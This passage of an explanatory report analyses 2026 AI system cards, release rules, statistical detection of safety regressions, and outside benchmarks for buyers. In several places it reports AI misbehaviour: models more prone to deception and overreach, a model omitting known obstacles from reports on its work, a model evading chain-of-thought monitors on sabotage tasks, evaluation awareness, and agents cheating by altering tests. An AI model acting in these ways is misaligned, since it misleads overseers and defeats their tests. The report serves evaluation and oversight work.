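responses, assuming that they are independent. Suppose the old model gives five bad responses about self-harm in every 100,000. If the new model tripled this to 15, the trial would need about 157,000 responses from each model, which is easy for a product as popular as ChatGPT.

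A more worrying possibility is that the rate tripled only in long, difficult conversations like the simulated ones. If such conversations produced a tenth of the old model's bad responses, the overall rate would rise from five to six per 100,000. Detecting that increase would take about 8.6 million responses from each model. A smaller trial would probably find no significant increase, even though the people at greatest risk were getting three times as many bad responses. The developer could check for this with far less data by comparing only long conversations in which the user showed signs of distress.

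The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict less directly than they seem to. The live trial should count for more in estimating how often ChatGPT users encounter bad responses, and the simulation in deciding whether vulnerable people need extra protection, unless the trial included enough conversations with them. A null result in a live trial shouldn't cancel a clear result in a simulation, because a missed regression on self-harm could lead to someone's death, while a false alarm would use up some of the developer's time and money.

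Releasing GPT-5.6 Sol was still defensible. The June version had scored high, and the new model's 0.901 was well above the 0.852 of the May version, which OpenAI had considered good enough to release. OpenAI could have reduced the risk further by sending conversations with signs of self-harm to the June version while it investigated the drop, much as Anthropic sends some requests about hacking to an older model.

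### Release rules

In these cases OpenAI decided what to do after seeing the results. A fixed rule would instead commit the developer in advance, for example by blocking any release that scores below 0.95 on self-harm.

Developers' published release rules are mostly about dangerous skills. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework leaves these people to judge what counts as sufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act.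 It overlaps with the older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI uses to set its own rules that may go beyond the law.

Other companies have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers. Most don't rely heavily on test scores. Only xAI and Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, put much more weight on quantitative benchmarks and so come closest to setting a required score. But the nine policies deal with severe risks, so they offer little guidance on what to do about a drop in a category such as gore or emotional reliance.

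For its behaviour categories, OpenAI refers in its cards to a "safety bar" that a model's underlying behaviour should meet, but gives no number for it. The company released GPT-5.5 Instant with a score of 0.703 on gore and GPT-6 Luna with 0.734 on under-18 emotional reliance. If it has minimum scores for those tests, they must be no higher than these, or someone must be able to waive them.

Relying on a minimum score alone has several problems. OpenAI chooses its challenging prompts because models fail them, so a score of 0.80 may be excellent on one set and poor on another. The minimum would also have to change whenever the prompts or the grader changed, and it would give developers a reason to prefer easier tests.

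A minimum pass rate would also be unreliable on small test sets. Suppose a developer required 95% on a category with 53 prompts, which allows two failures. A model that really passes 97% of such prompts would miss the minimum about 21% of the time, and a model that passes only 92% would meet it about 19% of the time. The developer would need several hundred prompts to tell these models apart reliably.

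However, leaving everything to judgement lets a developer find reasons to dismiss a bad result after seeing it. The explanations for the October regressions may be partly right, but OpenAI offered them for models it had chosen to release. To avoid this problem without setting a minimum for every test, a developer could decide before testing which categories will delay a release if they drop significantly, what evidence would count as an explanation, and who can make an exception. For the nickname problem, the evidence might be that human reviewers had labelled both models' responses and found no real increase in failures.

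On 28 September 2026, nine days before it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

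The contrast with the October release suggests that OpenAI weighs deception and overreach more heavily than a drop in one behaviour category. That makes some sense, because a deceptive model may also mislead its testers, which casts doubt on its other scores, and a classifier that blocks sexual content for teenagers does not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI could also give up GPT-6.1 Astra without losing much, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, reporting that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work.

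In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The argument also applies to the October regressions, where OpenAI chose the test, explained the result and made the decision. Outsiders could not have checked the explanation without seeing the failed responses.

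## Publishing the results, and how developers differ

A system card describes only part of a developer's testing, and the developer chooses which part, subject to any legal requirements. The table compares three cards from 2026: OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's for Grok 4.20. The Anthropic column describes the card's executive summary.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
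|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 September | 22 September | 7 April |
| Behaviour categories | A score for each, with extra tests for teenagers, agents and images | Comments on subjects such as illegal substances, surveillance and elections | One rate for all harmful chat requests |
| Absolute or relative | Absolute, beside an earlier model | Relative to Claude Opus 5, in words | Absolute, with no earlier model in the refusal table |
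| Size of test | Given for some tests, such as 1,810 prompt injections | Not given | "Several thousand" chat prompts |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for fixed jailbreaks, and a comment on significance for images | Mentions a margin of error | None |
| Over-refusal | Chart of helpfulness against safety | "Rarely over-refused" | No rate |
| System-level safeguards | Off in most behaviour tests, on for teenagers | Off in the agent tests | Off in the main refusal test |
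| Words for a decline | "regression", "decreased" | "slightly lower", "regressed" | "increased vulnerability" |

### OpenAI

OpenAI usually gives the old and new scores together. For example, the Astra card reports that resistance to prompt injection "climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%". Readers can see both the level and the change, and can work out the failure rates.

Verbal summaries of the results need more careful reading, because "on par" can include a lower score. OpenAI says Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety evaluations, but Astra did worse than Sol on hate in the tests that combine text with images. OpenAI says this regression isn't statistically significant, so "on par" here means only that OpenAI found no significant decline.

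OpenAI is more direct about another decline. The card opens with seven points about the launch, and one, on the first page, is that Astra's "monitorability has decreased", meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading the model's chain of thought. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

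It can be hard to find all the results for one model. OpenAI first reported on GPT-6 Luna in an appendix that it added to Astra's card on 22 September. It published a separate card for the October update, and its list of recent documents also includes an addendum for another Luna update on 29 October. Anyone who read only the appendix would miss the October regressions on tests for teenagers. A card may also leave out a version of the model, as the GPT-5.4 Thinking card did with GPT-5.4 Pro.

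### Anthropic

Anthropic summarises Opus 5.5's behaviour results as "broadly comparable" to those of Opus 5, then names several differences. The rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests was slightly lower, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Results on child safety and mental health were comparable, and those on election integrity were slightly lower but within the margin of error.

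This is a fairly full account of what got worse, but the summary doesn't give the size of the changes. "Slightly lower" could mean a fall from 99.5% to 99%, which would double the failures, or from 90% to 89%, which would increase them by a tenth. Readers need the scores to tell these apart.

The verdict of "comparable" also depends on which model Anthropic chose for comparison. In July, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as performing comparably to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 could still be worse than Opus 4.8 even if each model is comparable to the one before it, because small losses can add up.

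Some results are more informative when read together. Anthropic found that a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was better than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated influence campaign. In a different paragraph, it reports that the released model had become worse at handling conversations about influence operations. Opus 5.5 therefore seems both more capable of running such operations and more willing to help with them, although system-level safeguards may offset some of the added risk.

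Anthropic ran the agent tests without its production safeguards. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless security tasks and with those that could serve either attackers or defenders, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A developer could publish only the first result and present the model as the most useful one yet for defenders, while a critic who saw only the second could call it the least safe.

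Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests", but this describes the model, and users may have a different experience of the product. For hacking, the company chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks for now, while it works to make its classifiers block harmless requests less often. A security worker could therefore find legitimate requests blocked even though the model would have answered them.

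### xAI

xAI's results are easy to misread because its safest-looking numbers come first. xAI reports the share of harmful requests with which Grok 4.20 complied, and the share of prompt injections that succeeded. The model can run as a single agent or as several agents working together:

| Test | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a user jailbreak | 0.01 | 0.02 |
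| The same, with a system jailbreak | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) | 0.30 | not reported |
| Prompt injection (AgentDojo) | 0.33 | not reported |

xAI writes that Grok 4.20 refuses "almost all harmful requests in chat mode" and that it "refuses most requests" in AgentHarm, a public set of explicitly malicious tasks. Both statements are true, but the model carried out three in ten of the AgentHarm tasks without anyone having to trick it. xAI says it will continue to explore further protections, such as real-time monitoring.

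The single AgentHarm figure doesn't show which tasks the model accepted. xAI gives fraud, cybercrime and harassment as examples. If a test had equal numbers of tasks of those three kinds, a rate of 0.30 could mean that the model accepted 30% of each, or 90% of the fraud tasks and none of the others, a difference that would matter to a bank or a school.

That table also has no score for an earlier model, so readers can't use it to check for a regression. xAI says safety training greatly improved resistance to attack, but the card doesn't include a score from before the training. The blanks in the last column matter too, because customers can use Grok 4.20 with several agents, and the only adversarial chat score that differs between the two modes is worse with several agents.

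Where xAI does compare models, it reports one decline and gives a cause. Grok 4.20 is more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse, which the company calls "a side effect" of following system prompts better. The explanation is plausible and useful to businesses that write their own system prompts, but the result is still a regression.

For hacking skill, xAI instead compares its model with the best other models. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges in CyBench, a public test, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model doesn't substantially increase the risk because the best other models score at least as high. This is reasonable for attackers who can already use those models, but if every developer reasoned this way, only the leading model could ever count as increasing the risk.

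### Google, Meta and the Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a wider comparison. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. It published these grades in July:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
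| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− |

Risk assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous skills and its use of outside testers. The grade for current harms depends partly on public benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, that anyone can run on any company's models, and also on privacy, past incidents and military use. Information sharing includes whether a company publishes its system prompts, whether it reports incidents, and its positions on safety laws. None of these grades is a safe-response rate, so a B doesn't mean that a company's models refuse more harmful requests than those of a company with a C.

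The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got better grades than Meta for current harms but failed on risk assessment. The experts found that Z.ai was generally more transparent than other Chinese companies, and that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But none of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek has published a safety framework. Outside benchmarks provide some information about these companies' models, but there is much less evidence of how the companies decide that a model is safe to release.

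Google DeepMind received the same grades as OpenAI in every column of the table. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models, but says it's unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of its executives. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. One criticism of xAI was that it had no data on whether its models could do AI research. The skill tests in the Grok 4.20 card cover only weapons, hacking and manipulation, which fits that criticism.

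Small differences between the grades shouldn't count for much. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28 and Google DeepMind's 2.01, on a scale where a C is worth 2. Each score is an average of expert grades that the institute keeps confidential. If the individual experts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, a seven-person average would have a standard error of about 0.26, almost as large as the gap between the two companies. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is much more reliable. The grades are also older than many of the cards discussed here, including those for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

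### What a missing detail prevents

Readers can't calculate how much chance might have affected a score without knowing the number of prompts. Grok 4.20's 30% on AgentHarm would have a 95% Wilson interval from 22% to 40% if the test had 100 tasks, and from 27% to 33% if it had 1,000. Readers would need to know the size of the test to judge whether a successor that scored 25% was safer.

A published interval can make up for this, because the reader can work backwards from it. For a score p that isn't close to 0 or 1, and an interval that extends a distance h on either side,

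number of prompts ≈ p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / h)²

In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for hacking, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 57.0% of the prompts, with an interval from 51.9% to 62.1%. The interval's half-width, h, is 0.051, which implies that the test had about 360 prompts. OpenAI's behaviour scores would be easier to use if they had intervals like this one.

Relative results leave out the actual rates. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test it. That could be a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. A buyer can't judge from the ratio alone whether the new rate is tolerable, but the ratio is a good reason to look for the rate.

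If a developer leaves out an earlier model's results, the reader can see how the new model scored but not whether scores are getting better or worse. Checking the earlier model's card may not help, because the test may have changed between the two releases.

If a developer doesn't say whether safeguards were on during a test, readers can't tell whether a good score reflects the model alone or the model with its safeguards. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests by itself differs from one that refuses 70% and relies on a classifier for the rest, particularly for a customer who uses the model without that classifier. OpenAI ran some of Astra's tests on self-harm and violence both with and without a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. Reporting both results lets readers see how much the safeguard contributes.

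### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have good reasons to keep their prompts private, including the risk that a model will be trained on them. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected a statement in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the company had trained only on the public training questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. It had also trained on the public test questions. The published scores were still meaningful because they came from a separate set of questions that is not fully public, on which Anthropic had not trained.

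Publishing some prompts would also help attackers. Anyone who had OpenAI's fixed set of biology jailbreaks, most of which worked on GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers, would have tested ways to get past one layer of that model's protection. And a developer may not want competitors to copy the software and settings that get the best performance out of its models.

Critics accept some of this but point out its drawbacks. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large amounts of computing power or on settings that customers can't use. The researchers found similar practices across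 the industry.

These reasons justify withholding prompts and some details of method, but not the number of prompts. Knowing that a category has 53 prompts wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test. MLCommons publishes the size of its official test set while keeping the prompts secret, and xAI could replace "several thousand" with an exact figure at no risk. Developers could also safely publish confidence intervals and the number of prompts on which two models differed. A developer might not want to reveal that an important category has very few prompts, but that would be a reason to add more.

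If material does need to stay secret, a developer can let an outside organisation inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. The organisation could check a sample of the grader's verdicts, or check whether the failed responses support the developer's explanation of a drop. Readers would then have to trust the outside organisation, but they would no longer rely only on a company with a product to sell.

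### Corrections after publication

A system card can change after release. OpenAI begins the Astra card with a change log, which by the end of September had six entries on four subjects:

| Subject | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Test results | Revised Astra's health scores after finding a misconfiguration |
| Alignment tests | Explained which tests it had built after training, added limitations, and later updated some of the tests |
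| Reasoning about grading | Renamed and rewrote the section, removed a chart and added examples |
| Other products | Added appendices on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and on agents called dots |

In its revised section on grading, OpenAI distinguishes metagaming, in which a model merely reasons about how it will be graded, from oversight gaming, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Without this distinction, a reader could take every remark about grading as evidence of cheating. OpenAI also made clearer that it can measure only the reasoning that the model writes down.

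OpenAI removed the chart comparing models "to reduce confusion". That may have been right if readers were misinterpreting it, but the card now shows less than it did on the first day. The entry about the health scores gives the reason for the correction but not the old values or the direction of the change, so a reader who had relied on the old scores would need a saved copy to find out how wrong they were.

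The updates to the alignment tests created two sets of results for Astra. The main text has scores from the original versions, and the appendix has scores from the updated ones. A comparison between Astra and GPT-6 Sol should use the appendix scores for both models.

Anthropic also published a change log for its June 2026 card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within two days of publication, it had corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" but showed Fable's results. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so the wrong label could lead a reader to attribute a result to the wrong safeguards. Another correction changed the reasoning setting listed as Fable's best on one test from "max" to "high".

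Mistakes like these are unsurprising in long documents that companies prepare for a launch. A change log is evidence that the developer corrects errors openly, and a card without one may contain errors that nobody has reported. The most useful entries would include the old value, the new one and any conclusion that changed.

### What outside reviewers found

The researchers at Simula compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models. Their strongest criticism concerned regressions. Besides the sevenfold increase in compromising safety research, Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and the model handled self-harm risks less well. Anthropic had disclosed all of this, but the researchers thought it had done so quietly, under a reassuring headline.

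They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the whole industry has this problem. The pattern continued in later cards. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes "broadly comparable" before listing the declines, and OpenAI uses "on par with or better than" for results that include a drop in the image test for hate. However, OpenAI's opening point about monitorability is a counterexample, because OpenAI puts the bad news in the headline.

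The researchers had two criticisms specific to Anthropic. It had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, and it had added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Outside testers might mistake the effect of this safeguard for a lack of skill. Even so, the researchers judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'. The Future of Life Institute also graded Anthropic highest for information sharing.

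In its next major card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), Anthropic reported strong signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. To find these signs, an investigator examined the model's internal workings as well as its words, and a grader looked for cases where awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

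The missing estimate can matter a great deal. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of all transcripts, and awareness of being tested shapes the model's choices in 43% of all transcripts. The misbehaviour rate in the other 57% could be as high as 3.5%, if the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, or as low as zero, if it misbehaves only then, perhaps because it thinks nothing is at stake. Reporting the rate separately for the two groups would narrow this range, although the scenarios that make a model suspicious may also differ from the rest in other ways.

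Another review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), examines how Anthropic used its biology results. Teams of experts wrote research reports with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biological capability threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what result would have changed that decision. Without an answer, a developer can keep finding that the threshold is still some way off, even as each new model does somewhat better than the last.

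### Proposed reporting standards

The complaints in these reviews overlap enough to suggest what a card should contain. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, accepts that no card can include everything a developer knows, but argues that readers should be able to follow how the developer got from a test result to a conclusion. For that they need to know what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, which safeguards were on, what kind of attack the model faced, what rule the developer used to turn the score into a decision, and what uncertainty remains.

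OpenAI's older card for GPT-4o shows why the steps matter. OpenAI rated the model "Medium" for its ability to persuade people, although its text had only marginally crossed the threshold from low to medium risk and its voice was still in the low range. Samadi points out that people may repeat the label more readily than these qualifications. Quoting only "Medium" would make a borderline result for text sound like a firm finding about the whole model. In this case OpenAI had published the details, so a careful reader could find them.

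STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, turns similar principles into a checklist and a three-page template. It began with tests of chemical and biological skill. Developers who follow it report how many questions a test has, how they scored the answers, which version of the model they used and with which safeguards, and how uncertain the result is. They also explain how the test relates to a real threat and what they concluded from it. Most of this would apply to behaviour categories such as self-harm, but a standard for those would also need to cover over-refusal and the grader's error rates.

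AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside testers' independence, their access to the model and the transparency of their work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI models. AEF-1 would help with problems that better tables can't solve, since a developer could follow STREAM perfectly and still give outside testers only three days with an early checkpoint.

For an ordinary behaviour category, a developer could supply most of the missing information by adding four columns to its table: the number of prompts, the number that only the old model passed, the number that only the new model passed, and the share of the grader's verdicts that human reviewers confirmed. In the May row for gore, the number that only the old model passed was somewhere between 21 and 38. With the exact figures, a reader could calculate the p-value and an interval for the size of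 the drop without OpenAI having to reveal any prompts.

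## Using the results to choose or deploy a model

A published score describes how a model did on the developer's prompts in the developer's setup. Someone choosing a model for a school, a clinic or a security team needs to know how it will do with their own users. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A buyer can do this in five steps:

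1. Find the categories that match the intended use.
2. Check whether each score describes the bare model or the product.
3. Estimate how many bad responses users will get.
4. Compare the developer's scores with outside tests.
5. Run a small test with prompts from the intended use.

### Matching categories to the use

Most rows in a behaviour table won't matter much to any one buyer. The 16-point drop in GPT-5.5 Instant's gore score could put off a school, but a clinic would care far more about self-harm. These are reasonable places to start:

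| Buyer | Scores to read first | Legitimate requests to check | What the card may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Under-18 results for self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance | Sex education, the history of genocide | Whether the product does pupils' homework for them |
| Clinic | Self-harm, mental health and a health benchmark | Overdose thresholds, drug interactions | Patient privacy, local medical guidelines |
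| Security team | Prompt injection, harmful cyber requests, and defensive tasks at the team's level of access | Exploits for the team's own software | Security of the code the model writes |

A clinic shouldn't rely on AILuminate's grade for specialised advice, because that category checks for disclaimers rather than accuracy. A security team has to work out which of the five meanings of a low security score applies. It can also look at outside tests of defensive skill, such as the Cyber Index launched in September by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. The index combines three benchmarks of how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities. A high score suggests that an agent could help the team with that work, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could hijack the agent with a prompt injection.

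### The model or the product

MLCommons grades bare models separately from complete systems. In its English results, it graded two Mistral models from 2024, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, as Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. A buyer who relied on the Good grade but ran either model without the filter would get a system graded Fair. MLCommons advises buyers to use the grade for the configuration they will run.

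Even a small change to a system can invalidate its grade. Ghosh and colleagues write that, under the benchmark's rules, a developer that adds a new system prompt to a tested system must present the modified system as untested. Many buyers make this kind of change. A school that instructs a tested model to act as a warm, encouraging tutor called Max is using an untested system, and the instruction could plausibly make pupils more attached to it.

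A buyer can also make the opposite mistake and assume that protections in a well-known product come with the model. OpenAI's protections for teenagers in ChatGPT include settings and classifiers that the product turns on for certain accounts. A company that builds its own homework app on the same model shouldn't expect to get them automatically. It should ask OpenAI which safeguards apply to its account and whether the published scores include their effect.

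### Estimating exposure

Suppose a chatbot handles a million messages a month, and 0.1% of them concern self-harm. The model's safe-response rate on challenging self-harm prompts is 0.90, so it fails 10% of them. The simplest estimate is

bad responses = messages × share on the topic × failure rate on the topic

or 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 100 a month.

The weak point is the failure rate, which describes prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Many real messages about self-harm are easier, such as a parent asking about warning signs or a student looking for statistics. The estimate of 100 is therefore probably too high, but the card doesn't show by how much. The table assumes that the model fails 10% of messages as hard as the test prompts and 0.5% of easier ones:

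| Assumption | Bad responses a month |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 messages are as hard as the test prompts | 100 |
| Half are as hard | about 53 |
| One in 20 is as hard | about 10 |
| One in 20 is as hard, and a classifier blocks 60% of the bad responses | about 4 |

The same model could produce any of these results. A general office assistant is probably near the bottom of the table and a mental health service nearer the top. The true figure could exceed 100 if the service's users have longer and more difficult conversations than those in the test.

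Chance also adds uncertainty. If the 10% came from 100 prompts, its 95% Wilson interval would run from about 5.5% to 17.4%, or 55 to 174 bad responses per 1,000. Testing more prompts would narrow that interval, but it wouldn't show how many real messages are as hard as the prompts.

Rates from representative prompts avoid the problem of difficulty, but the calculation is different because OpenAI's forecasts are shares of all conversation turns and so already reflect how rarely a subject comes up. A forecast of 2 self-harm violations per 100,000 turns would mean 20 in a million messages. Multiplying by 0.1% again would wrongly give one bad response every four years. The forecast is also based on ChatGPT's mix of users. If self-harm comes up ten times as often in a clinic's chatbot, 200 would be a better guess than 20.

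The best data come from the buyer's own pilot. If staff read 300 of the self-harm conversations, checking one response in each, and find no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% by the rule of three, or fewer than about ten bad responses a month. If they find six, the estimated rate is 2%, with an interval of 9 to 43 bad responses a month. Either result is much more informative than the original estimate. The staff will probably need a filter to find these messages, so they should also read a random sample of messages it didn't flag.

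A buyer who has not run a pilot can ask the developer for the failure rate on ordinary messages about self-harm and the share of those failures that the product's classifiers block. The buyer can also ask for examples of failed responses, because a response that omits a helpline may count the same as one that describes a method of suicide.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate is useful to buyers because MLCommons tests different companies' models on the same prompts. It grades each one against a reference system, which combines the results of two small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). MLCommons picks the two that do best on the benchmark among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference system broke the rules in 1% of its responses, the grades would work like this:

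| Grade | Rule | Violation rate in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | More than one and a half times the reference rate | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 3% |

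The grade bands are so wide that a model's violation rate could more than double, from 0.6% to 1.4%, and the model would still be graded Good. A grade could also fall without any change in the model if MLCommons adopted a safer reference system. Buyers should therefore look at the grades for individual hazards and ask for the rates behind them.

In the English results, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got Very Good, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got Good. OLMo 7b, an older model that MLCommons included as a control, got Poor. These models date from 2024, so the grades don't help in choosing between current ones. They do show that a model's grade may differ in another language. Gemma 2 9b, a small Google model, got Very Good in English but only Good in French.

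A model may be missing from benchmark results because its developer objected. MLCommons says it left out versions of xAI's Grok-3, Tencent's Hunyuan and an NVIDIA model because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. It also warns that its benchmark has only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe.

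The grades assume a user with little or moderate knowledge of how to bypass safeguards. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which measures how much a system's safety falls under attack. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly every system did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. The draft results don't name the models, so buyers can't use the results to choose a model.

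### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's tracker is much more current. By early December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, including several from November. Gray Swan writes its own prompts and keeps them private. The table gives three of its results, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
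| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The weapons columns show the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The last column shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating is the more relevant result for most buyers. For example, an agent asked to fix a security flaw might instead alter the test that detects it. Another recent Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs, so models from the same developer and generation can differ a lot.

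Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about one in four, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. A model's break rate therefore depends heavily on who is attacking it. A school's pupils will mostly be less skilled than the prize winners, but a few may copy a method that a winner has published.

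### Artificial Analysis's Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. It averages the two rates but gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

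The weight given to each rate can decide which model scores higher. In the earlier security example, the old model refused 80% of malicious requests and helped with 95% of legitimate ones, while the new model refused 95% and helped with 70%. With equal weights, the old model scores higher, at 87.5 to 82.5. If refusals count double, the new model scores higher, at 86.7 to 85.0. A buyer should therefore look up both rates and apply their own weights. A security team that makes legitimate requests all day might prefer the old model, and a public chatbot might be better off with the new one.

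The first version of the Artificial Analysis index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, in areas including offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Artificial Analysis left out subjects where the right response depends on judgement or context, such as bias, manipulation and data privacy. It plans to cover some of these later, but for now a school can't use the index to check whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence, and a clinic can't use it to check whether a chatbot protects patients' data.

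Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. This makes sense for measuring what a malicious user could do, since that user could download an open-weight model and run it without classifiers too. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model behind a good classifier might get a safer system than the index suggests.

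### An outside test of agents

Arena, a platform that ranks models by users' votes, published its first safety ranking for agents on 3 December. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models in an environment cut off from the internet. The requests involved hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy. Each model tried each request five times, and other models graded the results.

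The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. They complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%) than for hacking (11.6%), so a bank and a security team could reach different conclusions from the same test.

Over five tries, the share of requests that a model complied with at least once rose to 28.8% on average, and was 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. If that model's tries had been independent, its share would have been about 95%, so it must have refused some requests consistently. Even so, a buyer can't treat one refusal as proof that a model will refuse the same request next time.

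Runs that began with the model using a tool ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for runs that began with text. In 29.5% of cases, the model eventually refused but had already taken some action, which a tester who read only the final message would have missed. Arena hasn't yet tested proprietary models this way, so the ranking can't show whether they do better.

### Agreement and conflict between tests

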